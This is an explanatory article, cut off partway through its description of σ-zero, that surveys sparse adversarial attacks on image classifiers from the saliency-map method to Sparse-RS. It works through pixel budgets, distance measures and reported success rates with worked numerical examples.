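# Adversarial images that change about one percent of pixels, and how far the comparison with text holds

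## What it means to change one percent of an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output while the correct answer stays the same. The best-known examples are photographs. A classifier labels a picture of a panda correctly, but after an attacker changes the picture slightly, it gives a different label, although anyone looking at the picture still sees a panda. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Researchers have studied this effect in neural networks for more than a decade, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the odd fact that the two pictures can look identical to the human eye.

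A perturbation can be small in two ways. A dense perturbation changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, while a sparse one changes only a few pixels, often well under one percent of the image, but can change each by any amount. Sparse perturbations can be compared to text edits, which also replace a few items and leave the rest alone.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a grey picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A classifier turns that list into one score per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. A slide from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, has an example small enough to do by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and there are three classes. Each class has a weight for every pixel and a constant to add at the end:

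- cat: 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8
- dog: 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0.0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9
- ship: 0.0 × 56 + 0.25 × 231 + 0.2 × 24 − 0.3 × 2 − 1.2 = 60.75

(The slide prints 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the −1.2.) The label is dog. A deep network passes the numbers through many layers of this sort, with non-linear steps in between, and also ends with one score per class. The standard name for these scores is logits, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also uses. Softmax, the last function, converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. It keeps the order of the scores, so the highest logit already determines the label.

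Suppose the correct class is dog. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15. When the margin is negative, the model's label is wrong, so an attacker tries to push the margin below zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a recent study of sparse attacks, defines success this way.

The attacker's most obvious tool is the gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes with each input value. For the margin in the example, the four rates are 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3. All are positive, so darkening any pixel lowers the margin. An attacker following the gradient would have little reason to change the fourth pixel, because its value is only 2 and lowering it to 0 would reduce the margin by just 0.6. But brightening that pixel to 255 reduces the margin to 28.7, because cat has a weight of 2.0 there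 and its score rises past ship's and nearly reaches dog's. The gradient correctly gives the slope at the starting point, but changing a pixel across its full range moves far from that point. This is a large part of why sparse attacks are awkward to compute.

A white-box attacker has access to the model's gradient, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, compare the black-box attacker to an ordinary user of an online service, who sends in a picture and gets back a label or a confidence score. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "ship". Targeted attacks are harder, so the success rate for one kind is a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

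Success rates need some care because there are two common measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose label the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model labels correctly both before and under the attack. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack changes the label of 900 of those, the success rate is 94.7 percent when only the 950 count as attacked, and robust accuracy is 5 percent. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports success over correctly classified images in one experiment and the error over all images in the next. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) points out that an image the model already gets wrong needs a perturbation of size zero, so if such images are included, the model's ordinary mistakes are counted as successes of the attack.

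Robust accuracy also depends on how good the attack is. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may succeed on an image where a weak one fails.

### Four ways to measure a change

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a distance. Four are in use, and each takes the list of changes, one per position, and reduces it to a single number:

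- ℓ0 is the number of positions that changed at all.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change.

Here are two perturbations of the four-pixel image, one sparse and one dense. Both turn dog into cat.

| | Pixel values | Dog score | Cat score | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
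|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56, 231, 24, 2 | 437.9 | −96.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse | 56, 211, 24, 255 | 411.9 | 419.2 | 2 | 273 | 254 | 253 |
| Dense | 0, 121, 0, 112 | 160.5 | 164.6 | 4 | 300 | 167 | 110 |

The changes in the sparse row are 0, −20, 0 and +253, so ℓ1 is 20 + 253 = 273, and ℓ2 is the square root of 400 + 64,009, about 254. In the dense row the changes are −56, −110, −24 and +110. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which divides the last three columns by 255 and leaves ℓ0 unchanged.

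The sparse change is smaller by ℓ0 and ℓ1, but the dense one is smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and arithmetic cannot settle which is smaller overall. People care whether the picture still looks the same, or at least still shows the same thing, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measures that perfectly.

The ℓ0 column ignores how much a pixel's value changes. If the attacker had shifted the fourth pixel by 1 instead of 253, ℓ0 would still be 2. An attacker limited only in ℓ0 therefore has no reason to keep the changes small, and can set each chosen pixel to whatever value does the most damage.

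### One percent, in pixels

A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so studies that look alike can count changes differently. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels has changed, as do Carlini and Wagner. Cinà and colleagues treat each channel as a separate position that the attack can alter, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 positions rather than 1,024.

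If an attacker alters only the red value in ten pixels of such a picture, 0.98 percent of the pixels change but only 0.33 percent of the channel values. A limit of 24 pixels allows up to 72 channel changes, three times as many as a limit of 24 channels. There is no fixed rate for converting one count into the other, because 24 channel changes can affect anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels. Croce and colleagues therefore treat the two limits as different problems whose results are "not directly comparable". The counts below are in pixels unless a study counts channels.

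Nearly all the experiments use images from three collections. MNIST contains small grey pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. The full ImageNet has more than 14 million photographs, but experimenters commonly use 1,000 of its classes and shrink each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Images | Size | Pixels | One percent, in whole pixels | Channel values |
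|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 10 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 502 | 150,528 |

One percent of an image can mean anything from 8 pixels to 502, enough to fill a block of roughly 22 by 22. Researchers' tests also vary in the percentage of pixels they allow to change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* allows 5 or 10 changed pixels on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, or 0.5 and 1 percent, and 20 on models trained to resist attack, or nearly 2 percent. On ImageNet it allows 20, 50 and 100 pixels, or 0.04, 0.1 and 0.2 percent. One percent is about the right order of magnitude for the tiny pictures but a large overestimate for photographs.

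### Dense perturbations came first

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which dealt with the dense kind. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 distance that would make the network give that label. Because the exact solution is hard to compute, they used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error on the wrong label, and they searched for the weight at which the network just began to give that label. The method worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set of photographs, every altered version was classified as "ostrich". The average distortion in that set was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps of brightness.

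A control in the same study is more informative than the ostrich examples. On MNIST, perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 was many times larger and made the digits hardly readable, yet 51 percent of them were still classified correctly. The size of the perturbations evidently did not cause the damage. The adversarial changes all pushed the score in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out.

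Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an argument and then into a very cheap attack. Take a score that is just a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. Move every pixel by the same small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each pixel adds its bit, and the score moves by ε × m × n. The largest single change is still ε however many pixels there are, but the total grows with n. (The dense attack in the four-pixel example needed changes as large as 110 because it had only four terms to add up.) For a real network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights by the gradient of the training error J, the quantity that training tries to make small:

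perturbation = ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to the image)

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a person can see the change but still read the digits easily, while one of the networks tested mislabelled 89.4 percent of them. On an ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time.

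Sparse attacks, the first of which followed within a few years, no longer keep the changes invisible. Croce and Hein print a photograph with only 0.04 percent of its pixels changed, and those pixels stand out because nothing limits how much their colours can change. Croce and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that such changes are visible but don't alter what the picture shows. This defence relies on the judgement that a careful person would still give the picture its true label, whereas Szegedy and colleagues could point to two pictures that nobody can tell apart. The judgement is easy enough to make for a photograph of a dog with twenty garish specks on it.

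Some sparse attacks look for the fewest pixels that will change the label of a given image. Croce and Hein's attack and σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, both do this. The result is a pixel count for each image, and the counts can be summarised as a median. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, so these attacks return the smallest perturbation they find, which may not be the minimum. Other attacks fix in advance the largest number of pixels the attacker may change, k, and search for any choice of k pixels and colours that changes the label. Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, works this way and always uses all k pixels, on the reasoning that a larger perturbation should succeed sooner.

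An attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels can also be scored on the fixed-budget test, by counting the images for which it needed k pixels or fewer. Cinà and colleagues report their results this way. The comparison is a little unfair to such an attack, because it spends effort removing pixels from solutions when the fixed-budget test doesn't require it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports experiments in which σ-zero often leaves many more images correctly classified at a given k than attacks built for that k. Low robust accuracy at k = 20 and a low median pixel count are both signs of a vulnerable model, but they are different measurements.

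Croce and Hein note that people working on email spam had discussed the problem for some time before it came up in object recognition. Croce and colleagues list language processing among the fields where an attacker can alter only a few items. People disagree about how far the comparison between text and images holds. On one view, a text is a sequence of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes), so editing a few of them is a sparse perturbation that flips the model's decision in the same way. On the other view, text differs in kind because its words carry the meaning, so swapping even one may also change the right answer.

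## The first attacks that changed only a few pixels

An attacker who can change only a few pixels must choose which ones to change and what values to give them. Choosing the pixels is the harder part, and the dense attacks didn't have to do it because they changed every pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and there are nearly 10^57 ways to pick 32 of them, too many to try. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers found several ways to choose pixels without testing every combination.

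### The saliency map

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) chose pixels using the Jacobian, a table of the gradients of every output with respect to every input. They introduced the idea on a network small enough to plot, with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output. They trained it to compute logical AND, so the output should be 1 when both inputs round to 1 and 0 otherwise.

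With the inputs at 1 and 0.37, the output is 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. Raising the second input to 0.43 raises the output to 0.95, which is wrong because 0.43 still rounds to 0 and so the right answer is still 0. A step of 0.06 (the paper prints 0.05) moved the output by 0.84, an average slope of 14. The slope is small when either input is close to 0, and an attacker who has the Jacobian can avoid those regions. The example is a little artificial, since the true label depends on a rounding rule and the network has only put its threshold somewhat below 0.5, but it shows that a network can be very steep in one narrow strip and flat elsewhere.

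For a digit classifier the attacker first picks a target class, say 7 for a picture of a 0. Each pixel then gets two numbers from the Jacobian:

- a: how fast the target's score rises as the pixel gets brighter
- b: how fast the scores of the nine other classes, added together, rise as the pixel gets brighter

saliency = a × |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and 0 otherwise

A high value means that brightening the pixel raises the target and lowers the rest. Very few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs, adding the two a's and the two b's. In their example, one pixel (a = 5, b = 0.1) fails because b is positive, and another (a = −0.5, b = −6) fails because a is negative. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a saliency of 26.55. An MNIST image has 306,936 pixel pairs to score.

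In each round, the attacker computes the Jacobian, finds the best pair of pixels, sets both to full white, and removes them from the search. The attacker repeats this on the new image until the network gives the target label or the changes reach a limit of 14.5 percent of the image, which allows 56 pairs, or 112 pixels. A pixel that seemed useful early on stays white even if later changes make it pointless.

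Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 digits from each of three parts of MNIST and tried to turn each digit into all nine others, making 270,000 attempts in all. They reached the target in 97.10 percent of attempts. The successful attempts each took less than a second and changed 4.02 percent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The average rises to 4.44 percent if we include the failures, which changed as many pixels as the limit allowed. Both averages are well above one percent, but every attempt was targeted, meaning it had to produce a specific wrong digit rather than any wrong digit.

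Setting pixels to black worked less often, succeeding in 64.7 percent of 9,000 attempts. The attack failed more often for the targets 1 and 7 than for 0, 8 and 9. The target also mattered when Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on an entirely black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the white pixels formed a digit that a person can clearly recognise. This casts slight doubt on the claim that the altered images keep their true label, since part of what the attack adds may be strokes of the target digit. However, people who saw the altered MNIST images mostly still read the original digit.

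The search over pairs also scales badly. Carlini and Wagner calculated that for ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, with three channel values each, the search would take about 2^36 (69 billion) operations per step. When they scored single pixels instead of pairs, the success rate fell sharply, and they recorded the attack as always failing on ImageNet.

### Starting from every pixel and working down

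Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack, from 2016, runs in the opposite direction. The saliency-map attack starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs, whereas theirs starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it from one pixel after another. Each round goes like this:

1. Run a dense attack that keeps the ℓ2 distance small, using only the pixels still in play, until the image gets the target label.
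2. For each of those pixels, multiply its change by the gradient at the new image. The product estimates how much that pixel contributed.
3. Put the pixel with the smallest product back to its original value and leave it there for good.

The rounds end when the dense attack can no longer find an adversarial example, and the result is the last one it found. That example may not change the fewest pixels possible, because the attacker may have frozen a pixel early that would have been useful later.

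The multiplication in the second step affects which pixel is frozen. Suppose one pixel has changed by 100 steps of brightness where the gradient is 0.01 per step, and another by 10 steps where it is 0.5. The first contributed about 1 and the second about 5, so the attack freezes the first, even though its change was ten times larger. Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler method of freezing the pixel with the smallest change, but it resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

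The dense attack inside each round minimises the squared ℓ2 distance plus a constant c times the amount by which the target's logit is still below the highest other logit. The constant starts very low, at a value such as 0.0001, and doubles until the attack succeeds. Running all this once per pixel would be slow, so each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one.

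Carlini and Wagner ran their attack and the saliency-map attack on the same MNIST network, with a random target for each image. Their attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the saliency-map attack changed 56 using gradients from the logits and 45 using gradients from the softmax outputs. Both saliency-map figures are higher than the 32 pixels that Papernot and colleagues reported, but Carlini and Wagner used a different network and set no limit on the pixel count, so their averages include the hard images that needed many changes.

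On CIFAR-10, the new attack had to change an average of 13 pixels for a random target. On ImageNet, against Google's Inception v3 network, it had to change 410 for a random target and 48 for any wrong label. An ImageNet picture of this size has 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, so 410 pixels is less than half a percent of the picture and 48 is about 0.05 percent. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, the average rose to 5,200 pixels, or nearly 6 percent of the picture.

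Every one of these attempts succeeded, partly because an attempt counted as a success however many pixels it changed. The attack success rate of 100 percent is therefore of little use, and nearly all the information is in the pixel counts.

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the experiment with the black image. None of the results looked like a digit, but the network still gave the target label, so the half-drawn digits of 2015 were apparently a by-product of a weaker search.

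### Searching without the gradient

Both of these attacks are white-box. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attacked a network without using its gradient. They used only its output for an image, mainly the probability of the true label.

An earlier version of their paper, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), begins with an experiment that picks a pixel at random, replaces its values with much larger ones, and checks whether the label changes. With a strong enough change, nearly 80 percent of the pixels tried on CIFAR-10 were each enough to change the label. MNIST had fewer such pixels, probably because most of a digit's image is background. On ImageNet, changing random sets of about 50 pixels, 0.1 percent of a picture, gave similar results. However, the new values could lie far outside the range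 that an image can hold, and such a picture could not be saved as an image file. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how networks respond to extreme inputs than about any practical attack.

The full attack keeps every value within range, so the attacker has to choose pixels more carefully. The attacker starts with a random tenth of the pixels. For each one, the attacker makes a trial image in which only that pixel changes, by a large amount, and records the probability of the true label. The attacker then makes a smaller change in the real image to the five pixels whose trials lowered that probability the most. In the next round, the attacker tests the pixels in ten-pixel-wide squares around those five. After changing a pixel, the attacker skips it for the next 30 rounds. The attack ends when the label changes or after 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels.

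The milder change multiplies a pixel's value by a constant, and a result outside the allowed range wraps around to the other end. On a scale from −1 to 1, for instance, multiplying 0.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, which wraps around to −0.8, so a bright pixel turns dark.

Trying pixels one at a time is a crude way of estimating the gradient. The earlier version of the paper reports that, on ImageNet, more than 23 percent of the pixels the search chose were among the tenth with the largest gradients, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. The search therefore recovers some, but not most, of the gradient information available to a white-box attacker.

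Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report the network's error over the whole test set, including images it already got wrong, so their results must be converted to attack success rates before they can be compared with the others. For one CIFAR-10 network, the error rose from 11.65 to 97.63 percent with 3.75 percent of the pixels changed, or about 38. If the images that were wrong before stay wrong, the attack success rate on the rest is 97.3 percent, almost the same as the reported error.

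On ImageNet, the attack's success differed greatly between two networks. It raised one network's error from 58.27 to 93.59 percent, succeeding on about 85 percent of the images that the network had labelled correctly. For a deeper network, with 19 layers, the error rose from 46.40 to 72.07 percent, a success rate of only about 48 percent. The attacks changed 0.43 and 0.55 percent of the pixels, roughly 216 and 276 in a picture of 224 by 224. Carlini and Wagner needed to change only 48 on a different network, so attacking without the gradient seems to require changing several times as many pixels, although the two tests differ in too many ways to give an exact ratio.

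### One pixel

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reduced the pixel budget to k = 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take any of 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible perturbations. That is far fewer than for 32 pixels, but still too many to try them all.

Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that improves a whole population of guesses at once and needs no gradient. Each guess, or candidate, consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In every round each of them gets a rival, built from three other candidates picked at random:

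rival = first + 0.5 × (second − third)

The attack makes each rival by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the formula's brackets, but they call it the usual formula, which has a minus.) For example, if half the difference between a candidate at position (20, 8) with colour (250, 100, 0) and one at (16, 10) with colour (150, 60, 80) is added to a candidate at (10, 12) with colour (200, 30, 40), the rival is at (12, 11) with colour (250, 50, 0). The attack tries the rival and the candidate it would replace in the image, one at a time, and keeps whichever gives the target class the higher probability. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as the candidates gather around a good pixel.

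The search runs for at most 100 rounds and stops early if the target's probability passes 50 percent. On CIFAR-10 a successful attack took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average, depending on the network. Su and colleagues call the attack semi-black-box because it needs the network's probabilities, not just its label, to rank the candidates.

Su and colleagues report in their abstract that changing a single pixel was enough to change the network's label for 68.36 percent of CIFAR-10 test images. This is the average for three networks, whose rates were 68.71, 72.85 and 63.53 percent. The figure needs some care because the images came from an altered version of the test set on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. That version has 300,000 images, including some that were duplicated, rotated, clipped or blurred, and some that already had random bad pixels. Su and colleagues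 also kept the images that the networks misclassified, and treated the network's original label as the true one. Many of these images probably had a small margin to start with.

The figure is also an untargeted success rate. Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every other class, and counted the image as a success if any of them worked. For a single target class, the success rates were between 17 and 23 percent.

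Su and colleagues then repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 images, using only those that the networks classified correctly. Changing one pixel was enough to fool the three networks on 22.60, 35.20 and 31.40 percent of these images. For a particular target class, the rates fell to between 3.56 and 6.00 percent, though with a smaller search. The generous rule about nine targets explains little of the drop from the first test, because applying it to the original images gives 22.67, 32.00 and 30.33 percent, almost the same as a direct untargeted attack. The drop must come from the cleaner images, from leaving out the misclassified ones, or from small changes made to the networks between the two tests, but the results aren't enough to separate these causes.

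A control on the Kaggle images supports this. A search that tried only random pixels in random colours still succeeded on 49.70, 41.72 and 15.57 percent of them, so for two of the three networks, random search could achieve a large part of the headline figure. The better estimate of the success rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures is roughly a quarter to a third, which is still remarkable for changing one pixel in 1,024.

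On ImageNet, the attack changed the label for 16.04 percent of images. The sample was 150 images, so the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower. The network was AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified only 57.26 percent of the unaltered images correctly. Each image was 227 by 227 pixels, so one pixel was about 0.002 percent of the image.

### Treating the decision boundary as flat

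By 2018 the available attacks were either slow or changed more pixels than necessary. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) introduced a faster white-box attack that relies on the shape of the decision boundary, the set of images for which two classes tie for the highest score and the margin is zero. Earlier work had found that the boundary hardly curves near a typical image, and a sparse perturbation would be easy to find if the boundary were perfectly flat.

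The four-pixel classifier from the previous section has a flat boundary, so it can serve as an example. Dog leads cat by 437.9 − (−96.8) = 534.7. For each step of brightness, the lead changes by 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0 at the four pixels, so the third and fourth affect it most. Removing the lead with the third pixel alone would require darkening it by about 267, but its value is only 24. Setting it to 0 reduces the lead by 48, to 486.7. Brightening the fourth pixel from 2 to 245.35 then makes the two scores equal, and brightening it any further changes the label. Two pixels have changed, and a real image can hold both new values.

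SparseFool does the same for a deep network:

1. Find a nearby point on the boundary with DeepFool, an earlier dense attack.
2. Compute the slopes there, and treat the boundary as flat.
3. Change the values with the steepest slopes one after another, each as far as needed or as far as its range allows, until the image reaches the flat boundary.
4. Check the network's real label, and if it hasn't changed, start again from the new image.

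The last step is needed because the boundary is flat only close by, and a large change to a few pixels can move the image to where the boundary curves. The attacker can also aim somewhat beyond the boundary, which takes fewer rounds and succeeds more often but changes more pixels.

Keeping pixel values within the valid range matters little for a dense attack, but Modas and colleagues showed that it matters a great deal for a sparse one. They first tried a version of DeepFool that minimises the ℓ1 distance and ignores the range. Against VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, it changed only 0.037 percent of the pixels and succeeded almost every time. When they clipped the pixels to valid values, the success rate fell to 13 percent, so most of the attack's apparent success had depended on invalid values. The random-pixel experiment of 2016 had the same flaw. A very low pixel count is therefore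 weak evidence of an attack's strength unless the attack stays within the valid range.

On MNIST, SparseFool changed 2.9 times fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack and ran 4.7 times faster. On CIFAR-10, it changed 2.4 times fewer pixels and ran 15.5 times faster. The comparison slightly favours SparseFool, because it could move each image towards the nearest wrong class. The saliency-map attack needs a target class, so Modas and colleagues chose one at random, though they counted any wrong label as a success.

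### How visible the changes are, and where they lie

CornerSearch, the attack that Croce and Hein published in 2019, needs no gradient and tries only extreme colours, with each channel either off or fully on. This gives a pixel eight possible colours, the corners of the colour cube: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. A CIFAR-10 image then has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 possible one-pixel changes, few enough to test every one. The attacker ranks them by how far each lowers the margin. If no single change alters the label, the attacker tries random combinations of several, favouring changes near the top of the ranking, and allows more pixels until the label changes.

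The ranking treats the pixels' effects as additive, which is only roughly true in a deep network. Drawing combinations at random makes up for some of the error, because a pixel ranked in the middle can still be tested with different pixels.

Pixels in pure red or cyan are easy to spot, so Croce and Hein's second contribution was a version of the attack that hides them. It limits each pixel's change according to how much the picture varies around it, either along the row or down the column, whichever is smaller. In a patch of clear sky both are near zero, so the pixels there can hardly change. A pixel on the edge of a window frame is also nearly fixed, since the picture varies across the edge but not along it. Only pixels in rough texture, such as fur or gravel, can change much. In colour pictures, the attack scales all three colour channels by the same factor, so a pixel becomes lighter or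 darker but keeps its hue.

The result is very hard to see, but an attacker who can't use the most damaging colours will generally need to change more pixels. An attacker who wants the changes to go unnoticed can therefore make smaller colour changes to more pixels.

In 2018, Danny Karmon, Daniel Zoran and Yoav Goldberg introduced LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise), which instead puts all the changed pixels in one square patch. There is no limit on how visible the patch can be, but it must not cover the main object. It takes up about 2 percent of the picture. For Inception v3, that is some 1,800 pixels (roughly 42 by 42), 37 times as many as Carlini and Wagner needed to produce any wrong label on the same network.

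Karmon and colleagues changed more pixels, but they could make patches that worked on images they had not used in making them, and at different positions within the picture. The other attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, and each changed pixel has to be in its proper place. A patch in the corner also leaves the object untouched, so there can be little argument about the true label. The ℓ0 distance does not reflect these differences because it only counts changed pixels. It is the same for 1,800 specks spread over a dog's face as for a coloured square of 1,800 pixels beside the dog.

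### The counts side by side

The table gives average pixel counts on undefended networks. Each success rate depends on the attack's goal. The success rates for Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan are the converted ones, which count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack. Attacks since 2020 have improved on most of these figures.

| Attack | Images and size | Pixels changed | Share of image | Access | Goal | Success |
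|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, Papernot and colleagues | MNIST, 28 × 28 | 32 | 4.02% | white-box | each other digit | 97.10% |
| ℓ0 attack, Carlini and Wagner | MNIST, 28 × 28 | 16 | 2.0% | white-box | random target | 100%, no budget |
| The same | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 13 | 1.3% | white-box | random target | 100%, no budget |
| The same | ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 410 | 0.46% | white-box | random target | 100%, no budget |
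| The same | ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 48 | 0.05% | white-box | any wrong label | 100%, no budget |
| Local search, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 38 | 3.75% | black-box | any wrong label | about 97% |
| The same, two networks | ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 216 and 276 | 0.43% and 0.55% | black-box | any wrong label | about 85% and 48% |
| One pixel, Su and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (original), 32 × 32 | 1 | 0.1% | black-box | any wrong label | 22.6% to 35.2% |
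| The same | ImageNet, 227 × 227 | 1 | 0.002% | black-box | any wrong label | 16.04% |

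## How current attacks choose pixels, and how often they succeed

Most of the stronger attacks since 2020 fix the pixel budget k in advance, but choosing which pixels to change is still the harder part. A CIFAR-10 image has more than 10^41 sets of 20 pixels, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet image has about 10^170 sets of 50. An attack can test only a tiny share of these, so its success depends on how well it moves from one set to a better one.

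### Where the gradient goes wrong

Moving a pixel across much of its range takes the image too far for the gradient to be a reliable guide, as the fourth pixel of the four-pixel classifier showed. The table compares the fall in the margin that the gradient predicts for each of the four pixels with the largest fall that changing that pixel can really cause:

| Pixel | Value | Gradient of the margin | Predicted fall | Largest real fall |
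|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1.5 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 231 | 1.05 | 242.55 | 258.25 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.9 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 348.45 |

The fourth pixel is clearly the best choice, although the gradient ranks it last. Darkening the second pixel also does more than the gradient predicts, because it replaces ship with cat as the runner-up.

The standard dense attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), adapts badly to this setting. It takes a small step along the gradient, then moves the result to the nearest image within the budget. In the sparse version by Croce and Hein, this second step undoes all but the k largest changes. A pixel that has only begun to change is therefore likely to be reset, while pixels that changed earlier are kept. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) note that this version tends to get trapped at a poor set of pixels.

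### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Sparse-RS, the black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, does without the gradient:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel fully off or fully on.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original values, and change the same number of new ones, again at random.
3. Query the network. If the margin has fallen, keep the new set. Otherwise go back to the old one.
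4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The attacker swaps fewer pixels over time. With k = 50 and a starting share of 0.3, the number falls from 15 at first to one near the end, when most large swaps would remove more useful pixels than they add.

Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on 500 ImageNet images, allowing 10,000 queries per image and changes to at most 50 pixels (k = 50), or 0.1 percent of the picture. It raised the error rate to 98.2 percent for a VGG network and 95.8 percent for a ResNet-50. The sparse version of PGD, which uses the network's gradient, reached only 87.0 and 81.2 percent. At k = 150, Sparse-RS changed the label of every image that the VGG network had classified correctly. It took 171 queries on average, and half the images took 25 or fewer.

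It may seem odd that a blind search needs so few queries. Croce and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier whose d inputs are each either on or off. An attacker who insists on the k most damaging changes has to test every input, which means 150,528 queries for an ImageNet picture. But an attacker usually doesn't need the very best changes. If any k of the m most damaging ones will do, swapping one at a time takes on average fewer than

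(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

queries. For k = 50 and m = 5,000, that is about 9,000. The calculation applies to a deep network only roughly, since a deep network is close to linear only near the original image.

Sparse-RS needs no gradient, so it can also test models whose gradient takes too much computation. Two MNIST classifiers of this kind had looked robust. On 100 digits, with 12 pixels changed (1.5 percent of the image), an earlier attack raised their error rates to 31 and 23 percent, while Sparse-RS raised them to 55 and 51 percent.

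Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, looked for the smallest pixel budget at which Sparse-RS fools an undefended network on every CIFAR-10 test image that the network classifies correctly. They tried one budget after another, which took several hours, and found that the attack needed 10 pixels for a ResNet-18 and 7 for a VGG-19. Changing about one percent of the pixels was therefore enough to fool the networks on thousands of images. For the ResNet-18, the 10-pixel attack changed 29.79 channel values on average.

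### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for the count

σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, looks for the fewest changes that will alter the label. The ℓ0 distance is no use to a gradient method, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and is flat everywhere else. Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth sum over all the changes v:

smooth count = sum of v² / (v² + σ), with σ = 0.001

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, almost a full change. A change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and one of 0.001 counts as 0.001. The sum of these values now has a slope that an attacker can follow.

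The attacker minimises this count, divided by the number of channel values, plus a term based on the margin. The margin term drops to zero once the label is wrong, so from then on only the count matters. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole sum, scale it so that its largest entry is 1, take a step, and clip the image to valid values.
2. Set every change below a threshold back to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
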